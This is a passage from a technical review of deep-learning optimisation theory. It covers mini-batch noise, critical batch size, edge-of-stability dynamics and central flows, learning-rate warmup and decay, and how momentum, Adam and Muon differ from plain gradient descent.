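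Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, which kept training stable. The gradient penalty takes more explaining. Earlier theoretical work had shown that SGD with finite steps behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4) × (average of ‖g‖² over the mini-batches)

The average squared length of a mini-batch gradient is roughly ‖∇L‖² + tr(Σ)/B, where B is the batch size and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the single-example gradients. SGD is therefore biased toward weights at which the examples' gradients are similar, with a strength proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate. In full-batch training the variance term disappears. Geiping and colleagues restored it without randomness by dividing the images into fixed blocks and adding the term to the loss as an explicit penalty.

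The full-batch runs still had one source of randomness, since the standard recipe flips and crops each image at random. To remove it, the researchers made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on this fixed collection. The full-batch network reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

The two results in the main experiment, 95.68% and 95.70%, are each averaged over five runs and are close enough to count as equivalent. A 90% confidence interval for their difference stays within about 0.3 points of zero, whether the reported error margins are standard deviations or standard errors. When the researchers applied the same settings to three other image networks, full-batch training did slightly better than SGD on all three, which suggests that the match wasn't just a result of tuning the recipe.

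Longer training and clipping recovered about 18 points of the original 20-point gap, so most of the gap had nothing to do with a preference for good minima. The penalty and the higher learning rate it made possible recovered the remaining 1.8, although making the changes in a different order might have divided the credit differently. This last gain is still substantial, since it reduced the error rate from 6.2% to 4.3%. It also required a deliberate substitute for the noise, so a theorist who left the noise out would have missed it.

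### One pass or many

Geiping and colleagues' mini-batch run went through the same images 300 times, whereas language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023), Vyas, Morwani and colleagues tested whether noise has the same effect in both situations.

They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic collection of 5 million images resembling CIFAR-10. They also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. For the repeated-pass runs, they used only 50,000 of the images and about 100 million tokens of the text. On ImageNet, they approximated a single pass with ten passes over altered images.

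With repeated data, large batches were ahead at first, but small batches eventually overtook them and reached a lower loss on new data. With fresh data, larger batches stayed ahead throughout. Their lead was expected, because the comparison was at equal numbers of updates and they had processed more examples, but it is informative that noise never became an advantage with fresh data.

Noise might still have led training to a different kind of solution. Vyas and colleagues call this possibility a "fork in the road" and contrast it with a "golden path" that noisy and noiseless training both follow. To distinguish the two, they trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 60% of the run and then switched to 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost the same curve, shifted in time, as the loss of a model trained with batches of 512 from the start. If the noise had led the model to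 a different kind of solution, its loss should not have matched that curve after the switch.

In a second test, the researchers compared pairs of models by the average total variation distance between their predictions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two models assign to each possible answer. At equal loss, a model switched to large batches differed from a model trained only with large batches about as much as two models trained only with large batches, but with different seeds, differed from each other. A model that kept its small batches differed more. The noise therefore affects predictions while it is present, but the effect disappears soon after the noise is reduced. Because the noise scale is η/B, lowering the learning rate at the end of training, as engineers usually do, should work similarly to increasing the batch size.

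The absence of a benefit from noise when every example is new could not have been assumed just because the network has nothing to overfit. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update and is often described as a protection against overfitting, could still improve single-pass training.

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the difference. In their analysis, a real pattern in the data pushes the network's predictions in a consistent direction, so its effect grows in proportion to the training time T. Sampling noise pushes them in random directions, so its effect grows much more slowly, at most as √(ηT/B). If the network reuses n examples, accidental features of those examples also push consistently, but their effect is weaker, of order T/√n. With fresh examples, that push averages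 to zero. This would explain why training can tolerate noise, but it gives no reason to prefer small batches, because the random part shrinks as B grows.

### Critical batch size

If noise brings no benefit in single-pass training, the choice of batch size depends only on training time and computation. Larger batches need fewer updates, which saves time when many chips work in parallel, but beyond a certain size they waste computation. McCandlish and colleagues worked out the batch size at which this waste begins.

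Let G be the true gradient and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. A step of size ε along the noisy gradient changes the loss on average by about

−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is progress and the second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. Choosing the best ε gives an improvement of

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

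When B is far below B_noise, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. When B equals B_noise, an update makes half the maximum possible progress, and larger batches add little. McCandlish and colleagues call B_noise the gradient noise scale. It is a property of the network and its data, unlike the noise scale η/B, which the engineer sets.

Averaged over a whole run, the same reasoning gives the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

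S = S_min (1 + B_c/B)  and  E = E_min (1 + B/B_c)

B_c is the *critical batch size*, S_min is the number of steps an enormous batch would need, and E_min is the number of examples a very small batch would need.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| B_c/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| B_c | 2 | 2 |
| 4B_c | 1.25 | 5 |

Increasing the batch size from B_c to 4B_c reduces the number of steps by 37.5% but multiplies the computation by 2.5. This might be worthwhile for a company that needs to finish training quickly, but for few others.

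McCandlish and colleagues tested the model on eight tasks, retuning the learning rate for each batch size. The critical batch size ranged from about 20, for a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to at least several million, for agents playing the video game *Dota 2*. A simplified version of B_noise, tr(Σ)/|G|², predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. The derivation covers only the training loss and the best next step, so noise may still affect generalisation.

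The critical batch size also grows during training. The gradient shrinks as the loss falls, while the variation between examples stays about the same, so averaging over more examples becomes worthwhile. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured this directly in language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. Retraining the smaller model with a batch size that grew with the critical size gave a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates.

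Longer runs can use larger batches for the same reason. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), researchers tuned Adam's settings separately for each batch size on models with up to 1.2 billion weights. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the resulting law, in which the critical size depends mainly on the number of training tokens D:

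B_c ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens

This gives a critical batch size of about 0.4 million tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4 million for a run of 152 billion. The threshold is gradual. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the law gives a critical size of about 1.2 million, but in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* the best loss with a batch of 2 million was within 0.004 of the best loss with smaller batches. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that the critical size also tends to be larger on datasets where training needs a larger batch to reach the edge of stability, a limit set by curvature.

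Most of these studies define the critical batch size by the loss. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) also defined it by ranking quality, for models trained on records of users' actions. The critical batch size was about 570 for the loss, but only a third of that for measures that reward placing the right item near the top of a ranking. An engineer who cared about ranking but chose the batch size by the loss would have wasted training examples.

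### Training with a batch of one

In McCandlish and colleagues' formula, reducing the batch size never increases the number of examples needed for training. Many engineers still believed that very small batches made training language models unstable, but Marek and colleagues traced much of this instability to a setting that others had left fixed.

Adam's running average of squared gradients keeps a fraction β₂ of its old value at each update. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient loses half its influence after about 13.5 updates. At a batch size of 512, this half-life spans roughly 7,000 sequences of text, but at a batch size of 1 it spans only 13 or 14, so the average is extremely noisy. Marek and colleagues keep the half-life constant in tokens. When the batch size changes from B to B*, they replace β₂ with β₂^(B*/B), which gives 0.9999 for the change from 512 to 1.

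Researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens at seven batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, searching jointly over the learning rate and Adam's averaging settings. SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor, a memory-saving variant of Adam, all did best at the smallest batch sizes, and the performance gaps between these optimizers grew with batch size. Training with small batches was also less sensitive to badly chosen settings. When they repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, changing β₂, one of Adam's averaging settings, by their rule removed the disadvantage.

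On a model with 1.3 billion weights, plain SGD with a batch of one matched a standard Adam recipe with a batch of 512, and Adam with a batch of one beat that recipe. The comparison was not fair, because the standard recipe used its default learning rate. On a model with 124 million weights, where the researchers tuned the learning rate for every optimizer, Adam did equally well at both batch sizes and SGD did slightly worse with a batch of one. The safer conclusion is that tiny batches use data as efficiently as ordinary ones.

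Marek and colleagues' result is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' finding that large batches did better in a single pass, because Marek and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of tokens, while Vyas and colleagues compared them after equal numbers of updates. McCandlish and colleagues' formula predicts both results.

Two studies disagree with the formula for small batch sizes. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) claims that the formula fails when engineers hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it at the end, as many now do. It proposes that the batch size that needs the least data is larger than the minimum and rises as the loss falls. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a law that also allows an optimal batch size above one. Marek and colleagues' reanalysis is a reason for caution, because an apparent optimum can come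 from settings that suit only one range of batch sizes.

### Essential or convenient?

For single-pass training, the evidence suggests that mini-batches are useful because they save computation, and that their noise makes each update less effective without leading to a noticeably different solution. A theorist who wants to forecast the loss can probably use the full gradient and add a correction for the noise that remains at the end of training. This conclusion is less certain for unusual behaviours in large models, because Vyas and colleagues tested predictions on small networks with batches of up to 512, and an average distance between predictions could hide a difference in rare responses.

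When training makes repeated passes over the data, mini-batch noise changes the result, often for the better, but Geiping and colleagues obtained the same accuracy from a penalty with no randomness in it. Neither of AISI's options is therefore quite right, since the noise is more than a convenience but isn't essential. Deleting the noise from a theoretical model creates a consequential gap, but replacing it with the right penalty may be harmless. This is compatible with the Discretization Hypothesis, because another method supplied the benefit. The equivalence has so far been demonstrated for image classifiers, and the experiment would have to be repeated on language models to know whether it holds there.

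Developers also reuse text to train language models when they run short of it, and fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. Marek and colleagues, for instance, made five passes over a set of mathematics problems. AISI notes that most companies rely on fine-tuning to keep their models safe. If fine-tuning repeats its data, batch size could affect how a model learns to refuse a request, even when it made little difference in pretraining.

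## Learning rates, finite steps and schedules

Full-batch gradient descent removes the noise from training, but it still differs from gradient flow because its steps have finite length. A long enough step overshoots the minimum. The learning rate therefore limits how curved the loss can be before training becomes unstable.

### The stability limit

The single weight used earlier to compare gradient descent with gradient flow had a curvature of 1. With a general curvature λ, its loss is L = λθ²/2 and its gradient is λθ, so each step of gradient descent gives

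θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηλθ(t) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t)

The weight converges to zero only if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature λ means λ < 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. A curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum, at half its previous distance. At a curvature of 210 the factor is −1.1, so each step also crosses the minimum but leaves the weight 10% further away.

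A network has many weights, but its loss is approximately quadratic near any point. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, gradient descent behaves as it does for the single weight above, with the eigenvalue as the curvature. The largest eigenvalue, called the *sharpness* S(θ), reaches the limit first. For example, on a quadratic loss with curvatures of 20 and 1, gradient descent converges at η = 0.09 and diverges at η = 0.11, even though the flatter direction alone would converge at any rate below 2.

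Classical optimisation theory turns this into a guarantee. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, then

L(θ(t+1)) ≤ L(θ(t)) − (η/2)(2 − ηℓ)‖∇L(θ(t))‖²

The loss falls at every step as long as η < 2/ℓ, and the guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/ℓ. An engineer could apply this theory to a quadratic loss by measuring the sharpness and choosing a learning rate to suit it, because the curvature is the same everywhere. The sharpness of a neural network's loss, however, changes during training.

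### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness throughout full-batch training. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. The sharpness rose to the limit of 200, and the weights then began to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the quadratic approximation predicts. About 215 steps later, the bouncing was large enough to make the loss spike.

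The loss then started falling again, with frequent small increases, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η. On a quadratic loss, training would have diverged from that point. The researchers call the rise in sharpness *progressive sharpening* and the regime that follows the *edge of stability*. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had in effect conjectured both in 2020, based on experiments with mini-batches.

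A further test showed that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. The researchers trained a network at η = 2/200 until training reached the edge of stability, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new edge, 300. They also observed training at the edge of stability in eleven small image networks with various architectures and activation functions, in a transformer trained on text, in deep linear networks, and in standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10.

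For many of these networks, gradient descent stayed close to gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η and departed from it soon afterwards. For the deep linear network and the transformer, it departed earlier, so a sharpness below 2/η does not guarantee that gradient flow is a good model of gradient descent.

Smaller steps would avoid the edge, but training would take many more of them. The researchers calculated how many for VGG, a standard image classifier. Under a close numerical approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To keep 2/η above that peak, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training to 99% accuracy would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16. At that rate, the limit 2/η is 12.5, so gradient flow passes through regions almost 180 times sharper than the limit.

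The textbook rule also did badly when the researchers reset the learning rate to 1/S at every step. This guarantees that the loss falls, but the rate has to shrink as the sharpness S grows. A fixed rate of 1/S, with S measured once at the start, did much better, even though it often increased the loss.

Whether this gap matters depends on what is being predicted. Gradient flow correctly predicts that VGG can reach 99% training accuracy, but it badly mispredicts the sharpness during training. Using it to choose a safe learning rate would make training about 50 times slower than necessary.

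### How training stabilises itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training at the edge doesn't diverge. The explanation requires one more term than the usual quadratic approximation. Suppose the weights have bounced a distance x from a reference point θ̄ along u, the sharpest direction. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

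The term xSu makes the weights bounce. The term ½x²∇S points in the direction in which sharpness increases fastest, so gradient descent, which moves against the gradient, pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The bounces cancel out, but these pushes accumulate because x² is positive on both sides of the reference point.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. If only one direction is unstable, a simplified version of the dynamics is

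x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) ≈ y(t) + η(α − βx(t)²/2)

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly bouncing lowers it. These equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the bouncing grows exponentially.
3. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the downward push outweighs progressive sharpening, and the sharpness starts to fall.
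4. The bouncing is still large at that point, so the sharpness continues to fall until it is below 2/η. The bouncing then dies down and the sharpness begins to rise again.

The sharpness drops suddenly because x is squared in the second equation. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, x grows by 10% per step. After 25 steps, x is about 11 times as large, but its effect on the sharpness is about 117 times as large. After a change of variables, a continuous version of the cycle is the same as a standard predator-prey model, in which predators multiply when prey are plentiful and then reduce the prey.

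On average, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising L(θ) subject to S(θ) ≤ 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved that training follows this constrained path closely for a limited number of steps, under conditions they checked in experiments. In full-batch runs of two small image networks and a two-layer transformer, their predicted loss and sharpness closely matched the measured values, while gradient flow drifted steadily away. In some other experiments, especially with the logistic loss common in classification, the basic equations were inaccurate and they needed a more general version.

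The proof assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is unstable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) got an exact result for a simpler problem in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. They constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Many other well-understood problems, such as matrix factorisation, can also converge from a region of high sharpness, but they often end much further below 2/η. The training dynamics of Zhu and Wang's function also bifurcate, as those of neural networks sometimes do, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) pursues the bifurcation approach.

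### Central flows

In a real network, several directions usually become unstable, and their bouncing interacts, often chaotically. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty by predicting only the average path. Simon and colleagues cite this work, published at a conference in 2025, for using a curvature penalty to reproduce full-batch runs.

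To find the average path, take the expansion of the gradient above and average it over many bounces. The term xSu disappears because x averages to zero, but the average of x² is the variance of the bouncing, σ². With one step as the unit of time, this gives

dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)]

which is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. The researchers did not fit σ² to the data. Under this flow, the sharpness changes at the rate ηα − ½ησ²β, and experiments show that it stops rising at 2/η. Setting the rate to zero gives σ² = 2α/β, which is the square of the threshold in Damian and colleagues' cycle. When several directions are unstable, a matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine all its entries. When none is unstable, the penalty vanishes and the equation reduces to gradient flow.

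Researchers tested the *central flow* on six architectures by running it alongside the real optimizer from the same weights. Three were image classifiers (a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) trained on 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes. The other three (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model) learned to sort sequences of eight numbers. The researchers derived separate central flows for gradient descent, RMSProp (Adam without momentum) and a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all the weights.

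In most runs, the central flow stayed close to the real weights while gradient flow moved steadily away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the bouncing. The evidence is mainly in plots, with no single number for the error. The networks' outputs, which may be the most important comparison for questions about behaviour, generally matched between the central flow and the real optimizer, whereas gradient flow gave different outputs during training. The effect of finite steps on these small networks therefore seems to come almost entirely from the curvature penalty, and the details of the bouncing hardly matter.

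The approximation is less accurate at very high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks whose components have sharp corners, such as the ReLU activation function. It is also generally less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than with squared error. Calculating the flow takes so much computation that the researchers could use only small networks and datasets. They expect the approximation to work at larger sizes because others have seen the edge of stability there, but they have not tested this.

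Some corrections to gradient flow fail at the edge of stability. The theory behind Geiping and colleagues' gradient penalty implies that full-batch gradient descent should behave like gradient flow with (η/4)‖∇L‖² added to the loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that this term slightly improved the match with gradient descent while training was stable, but failed at the edge, where most of the discrepancy arises. The stochastic differential equation for SGD reduces to gradient flow as the batch grows to include all the data, so it also misses the edge of stability in full-batch training, where researchers understand it best.

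Mini-batches are the most serious limit on these results. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues note that during SGD the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, let alone one that can be calculated from η. Larger steps and smaller batches both lower the sharpness, and language-model pretraining may need a large batch to reach the edge of stability. A central flow for SGD would have to average over sampling noise as well as bouncing, and it isn't clear that there is a single smooth path that SGD follows.

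### Are finite steps just an approximation?

Central flows support the Discretization Hypothesis in one respect, because a continuous process can reproduce what finite steps do. Cohen, Damian and colleagues even suggest that one could regard the central flow as the true training process and gradient descent as a noisy version of it that takes less compute.

The comparison with solving a differential equation numerically fits less well. Smaller steps bring a numerical answer closer to a fixed solution, but the central flow itself depends on the learning rate η, which sets the limit on curvature. Smaller steps bring training closer to gradient flow, which may take a different path through the weights than the central flow. The learning rate therefore sets the speed of training and determines which regions the weights can stay in. A theorist can account for the speed by rescaling time, but the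 model must still include the curvature limit.

The penalty's effect also depends on the optimizer. It makes gradient descent reduce the loss more slowly than gradient flow from the same point, because it blocks movement towards sharper regions. RMSProp adapts its step sizes to the curvature, so it benefits from staying in flatter regions. In an ablation that removed the penalty from RMSProp's central flow, the flow entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. This shows that the penalty is part of the reason RMSProp trains quickly.

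### Why engineers warm up the learning rate

Engineers rarely use one learning rate for a whole run. A typical schedule starts with a *warmup*, in which the rate rises from a low value, and ends with a *decay*, in which it falls.

Justin Gilmer and co-workers found in 2021 that warmup allows training at a higher learning rate, and self-stabilization may explain why. Suppose a network starts with a sharpness of 1,000 and an engineer wants to use η = 0.01. The factor in the sharpest direction is 1 − 10 = −9, and the weights may diverge before the sharpness falls. At η = 0.0021, the factor is only −1.1. Mild oscillation then reduces the sharpness to the limit for that rate, about 950, and the engineer can raise the rate slightly and repeat.

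On this account, a network needs warmup only if its initial sharpness is well above the limit for the intended learning rate. VGG started at a sharpness of 6.3, below its limit of 12.5 at η = 0.16. Even a network that starts above its limit can sometimes train without warmup. Aitor Lewkowycz and co-workers observed in 2020 that gradient descent sometimes "catapults" such a network into a flatter region and then converges. Damian and colleagues present their explanation of warmup as a consequence of the theory but report no experiment that isolates it. Such an experiment could start networks at different sharpnesses and check whether the benefit of warmup depends on how far each starts above its limit.

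### Why engineers lower it again

A common picture of training at the edge is a river valley. The weights bounce between steep walls while moving slowly along the valley floor, which Kaiyue Wen and co-workers call the river. The loss that an engineer sees is higher than the loss on the floor. In a direction with curvature 2/η, bouncing with variance σ² adds an average of

½ × (2/η) × σ² = σ²/η

to the loss. Lowering the learning rate removes this excess quickly. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the factor in a direction with curvature 200 changed from −1 to −1/3, so the quadratic approximation implies that the bouncing shrank to a third of its size with each step.

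Much of the fall in loss at the start of learning-rate decay may therefore reflect earlier progress along the valley that the bouncing had hidden. Vyas and colleagues saw a similar effect with mini-batch noise, where the loss dropped sharply after they switched to a larger batch. Averaging the weights over recent steps can also estimate the position of the valley floor without changing the learning rate. So matched-loss comparisons should use either models taken after decay or averaged weights. Otherwise, two models may have the same loss even though one has made more progress along the valley, because it is also bouncing more.

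Lowering the learning rate also has a lasting effect, because it raises the limit on sharpness. In the same experiment, the sharpness started climbing towards 300 as soon as the rate fell. A schedule therefore controls both how fast the weights move and how sharp the loss can become at each stage of training. Decay can also affect how well a network performs after later quantization, and the best peak rate may change with model size.

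### A convex bound that works too well

Optimisation theory offers another way to compare schedules. Assume that the loss is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Let D be the distance from the initial weights to a minimum θ*, G the greatest length of any gradient, and η_t the learning rate at step t. Writing out the squared distance to θ* after one step and using convexity gives

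‖θ(t+1) − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ(t) − θ*‖² − 2η_t(L(θ(t)) − L(θ*)) + η_t²G²

Adding this up over the run shows that the average excess loss, with each step weighted by its learning rate, is at most

(D² + G² Σ η_t²) / (2 Σ η_t)

Higher learning rates cover the distance D in fewer steps but increase the other term in the bound. This bound doesn't depend on the order of the rates, so it cannot explain why engineers put the low ones at the end. Bounds on the loss of the final weights do depend on the order, but they are more complicated.

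Fabian Schaipp and co-workers reported in 2025 that a bound from convex theory tracks the results of real learning-rate schedules for large models. This is surprising because the bound assumes a convex loss, and that assumption is false for deep networks. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe the loss of a deep network as profoundly non-convex, with many saddle points, plateaus and separate local minima.

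If the match holds up, assuming convexity may be harmless when choosing between schedules, and an engineer could use the bound without knowing why it works. The match would not show that the loss is convex. Convex theory gives no reason to expect a non-convex loss to stay below the bound, let alone follow it closely. One possible explanation is that the weights mostly bounce in directions where the loss curves upwards, so a schedule has much the same effect as in a convex bowl. But Cohen, Damian and colleagues warn against taking the valley picture to imply local convexity, since the Hessian generally has negative eigenvalues as well.

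All the minima of a convex loss are equally low, and the theory predicts only how close the loss gets to that level. The bound therefore also cannot help predict which of a network's many low-loss solutions a schedule will find.

### Why sharpness rises, and what it does to the network

Self-stabilization explains why sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises. Damian and colleagues assume this rise, called progressive sharpening, and the derivation of central flows relies on experimental evidence for it. Researchers have proved that it occurs in some simple cases, such as a two-layer network, but there is no general explanation.

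Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that sharpness rises less when the network is wide or shallow or the task is easy. In the infinite-width limit that produces the kernel regime, the Hessian hardly changes during training, so there is no progressive sharpening. A theorist who starts from that limit could wrongly conclude that finite steps are harmless, because with constant curvature any learning rate that is stable at the start remains stable. The effects of finite width and finite step size therefore have to be studied together.

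It is also unclear how the limit on sharpness affects what a network learns. Damian and colleagues found in one standard setting that full-batch training generalised better with a high learning rate, which fits Barak's observation that lower rates often produced worse networks. But a higher rate changes the whole path of training, so these results do not show that lower sharpness caused the improvement. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues say they are not claiming any connection between sharpness and generalisation. The best results also usually require small batches, which the full-batch theory leaves out.

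Central flows can't answer this question by themselves because they treat the loss as a black box. They predict how strongly the learning rate penalises curvature, but not which features the penalty favours or which layers it changes. Researchers could train some networks with large steps, some with small steps, and some with small steps plus an explicit limit on sharpness, then compare their features and out-of-distribution behaviour at the same loss. If the networks with the explicit limit matched those trained with large steps, and both differed from those trained with small steps alone, the limit on sharpness would be the likely cause of the difference.

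## Momentum, Adam and Muon

Most theory of finite steps describes plain gradient descent, but engineers almost always train language models with optimizers that change the gradient before applying it. Ignoring this difference may lead to wrong predictions only about the speed of training, or also about which solution training reaches.

### What each optimizer does to the gradient

*Momentum* carries part of the previous updates into the next one:

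m(t+1) = βm(t) + g(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − γm(t+1)

Here g is the mini-batch gradient, γ is the learning rate, and β is usually 0.9. Momentum amplifies steady gradients relative to alternating ones. If the gradient stays the same, m grows to 1/(1 − β) times the gradient's size, or ten times when β = 0.9. If the gradient alternates in sign, m settles at about half the gradient's size.

*Adam*, as noted earlier, divides an average of recent gradients, m, by the root of their average square, √v. The usual version, AdamW, adds a final term:

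θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η m(t)/(√v(t) + ε) − ηλθ(t)

The last term is decoupled weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same proportion. The older method added a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam then divided the penalty's gradient by √v as well, so weights with large gradients decayed less than the rest.

*Muon* works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon takes the momentum matrix M and sets all these strengths to roughly 1. To do this cheaply, it applies the following step five times:

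M → M(aI + bMᵀM + c(MᵀM)²)

Each step of Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration turns a singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵, with constants a, b and c that push it towards 1. Engineers who use Muon usually leave the input embeddings and the output layer to AdamW.

Suppose two weights have constant gradients of 1 and 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD moves them by 0.01 and 0.00001 per step, and momentum keeps the same 1,000-to-1 ratio. *Sign descent*, which uses only the sign of each gradient, moves both by 0.01. Adam does almost the same, because m/√v is close to 1 for any constant positive gradient. When a gradient keeps changing sign, m is small compared with √v, and Adam moves that weight less.

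Muon equalises the strengths of patterns across a gradient matrix instead of the step sizes of individual weights. Suppose the gradients in a 2×2 matrix are all 1, except for 0.996 in the bottom right corner. Sign descent moves all four weights equally. But the matrix combines two patterns. The stronger one moves all four weights almost equally, and the other, about 1,000 times weaker, moves the diagonal weights one way and the other two the opposite way. An exact version of Muon gives both patterns the same strength. They then nearly cancel on the diagonal, so only the two off-diagonal weights move appreciably.

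### When momentum makes a difference

One common explanation of why momentum helps is that it averages recent gradients and so reduces noise. Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, argue that this noise reduction brings little benefit. They compare momentum with SGD at a learning rate of η = γ/(1 − β), so that both methods move at the same average speed.

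At β = 0.9, momentum reduces the variance of each update by a factor of 19. However, the error in one gradient also affects many later updates, and these errors add up. If the true gradient is constant, the weights have nearly the same variance after many steps with or without momentum. Wang and colleagues prove that for a small learning rate η, SGD with momentum and SGD without it have similar distributions of outcomes over about 1/η steps. Over about 1/η² steps, they also drift in the same way along a connected set of minima, so momentum does not favour minima that generalise better any more than plain SGD does.

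Momentum also made little difference in their experiments. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on five tasks with 512 examples per class, average accuracy with and without momentum differed by at most 0.7 points. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet with batches of 1,024, SGD performed about as well without momentum as with it.

With larger batches, momentum did significantly better. Larger batches allow higher learning rates, and curvature then becomes the main limit on step size. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, momentum relaxes the earlier stability condition, ηλ < 2, to

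ηλ < 2(1 + β)/(1 − β)

which is 38 at β = 0.9. At equal average speed, momentum can thus tolerate 19 times as much curvature. Wang and colleagues checked that curvature was responsible by modifying both optimizers on CIFAR-10 so that its total effect shrank while progress and noise stayed on the same scale. Momentum's advantage disappeared.

A theorist can therefore probably leave out momentum when noise limits the learning rate, but not when curvature does. The proof also fails if β is so close to 1 that momentum averages gradients over about 1/η steps, and it covers momentum in SGD but not in Adam.

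### Why Adam beats SGD on language models

J. Zhang and co-workers proposed in 2020 that Adam copes better with the noise of language data, in which a few mini-batches give gradients with extreme errors. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested this by enlarging the batch until it contained almost the whole dataset. They retuned the learning rate for each batch size and used three seeds. If noise caused Adam's lead, larger batches should have shrunk it, but the lead grew, especially on language tasks, even when they compared runs with similar numbers of updates.

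Kunstner and colleagues also found that sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam in full-batch training. With small batches, sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD. So sign descent may be a better simplified model of Adam than gradient descent is when batches are large.

A second explanation is that Adam learns rare words faster than SGD. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-small on text and grouped the tokens by frequency. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam improved on every group. Because word frequencies follow a power law, rare words together make up a large share of text, and slow progress on them keeps the average loss high.

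A simplified version of the problem gives each word k its own weight w_k and loss w_k²/2, multiplied by the word's frequency π_k. Gradient descent with learning rate α then gives

w_k(t) = (1 − απ_k)^t w_k(0)

If a common word has a frequency of 0.1, gradient descent with a learning rate of α = 10 solves for its weight in one step. For a word with a frequency of 0.0001, the same learning rate takes 693 steps to halve the weight. A much larger learning rate would make the common word's weight diverge. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed because the frequency changes the size of the gradient but not its sign.

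To show that rarity was the cause, Kunstner and colleagues created the same imbalance in images. They added about 10,000 classes of five images each to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per class. They made the new classes by copying digits and marking them with barcodes. Both optimizers had fitted the original data, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which were half of the new dataset, while Adam learned both halves. When they trained an image classifier on ImageNet, the gap between optimizers also appeared only after they made the classes imbalanced. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD, as the explanation predicts. But imbalance does not always slow gradient descent, which learns rare examples quickly if the examples hardly interact with one another.

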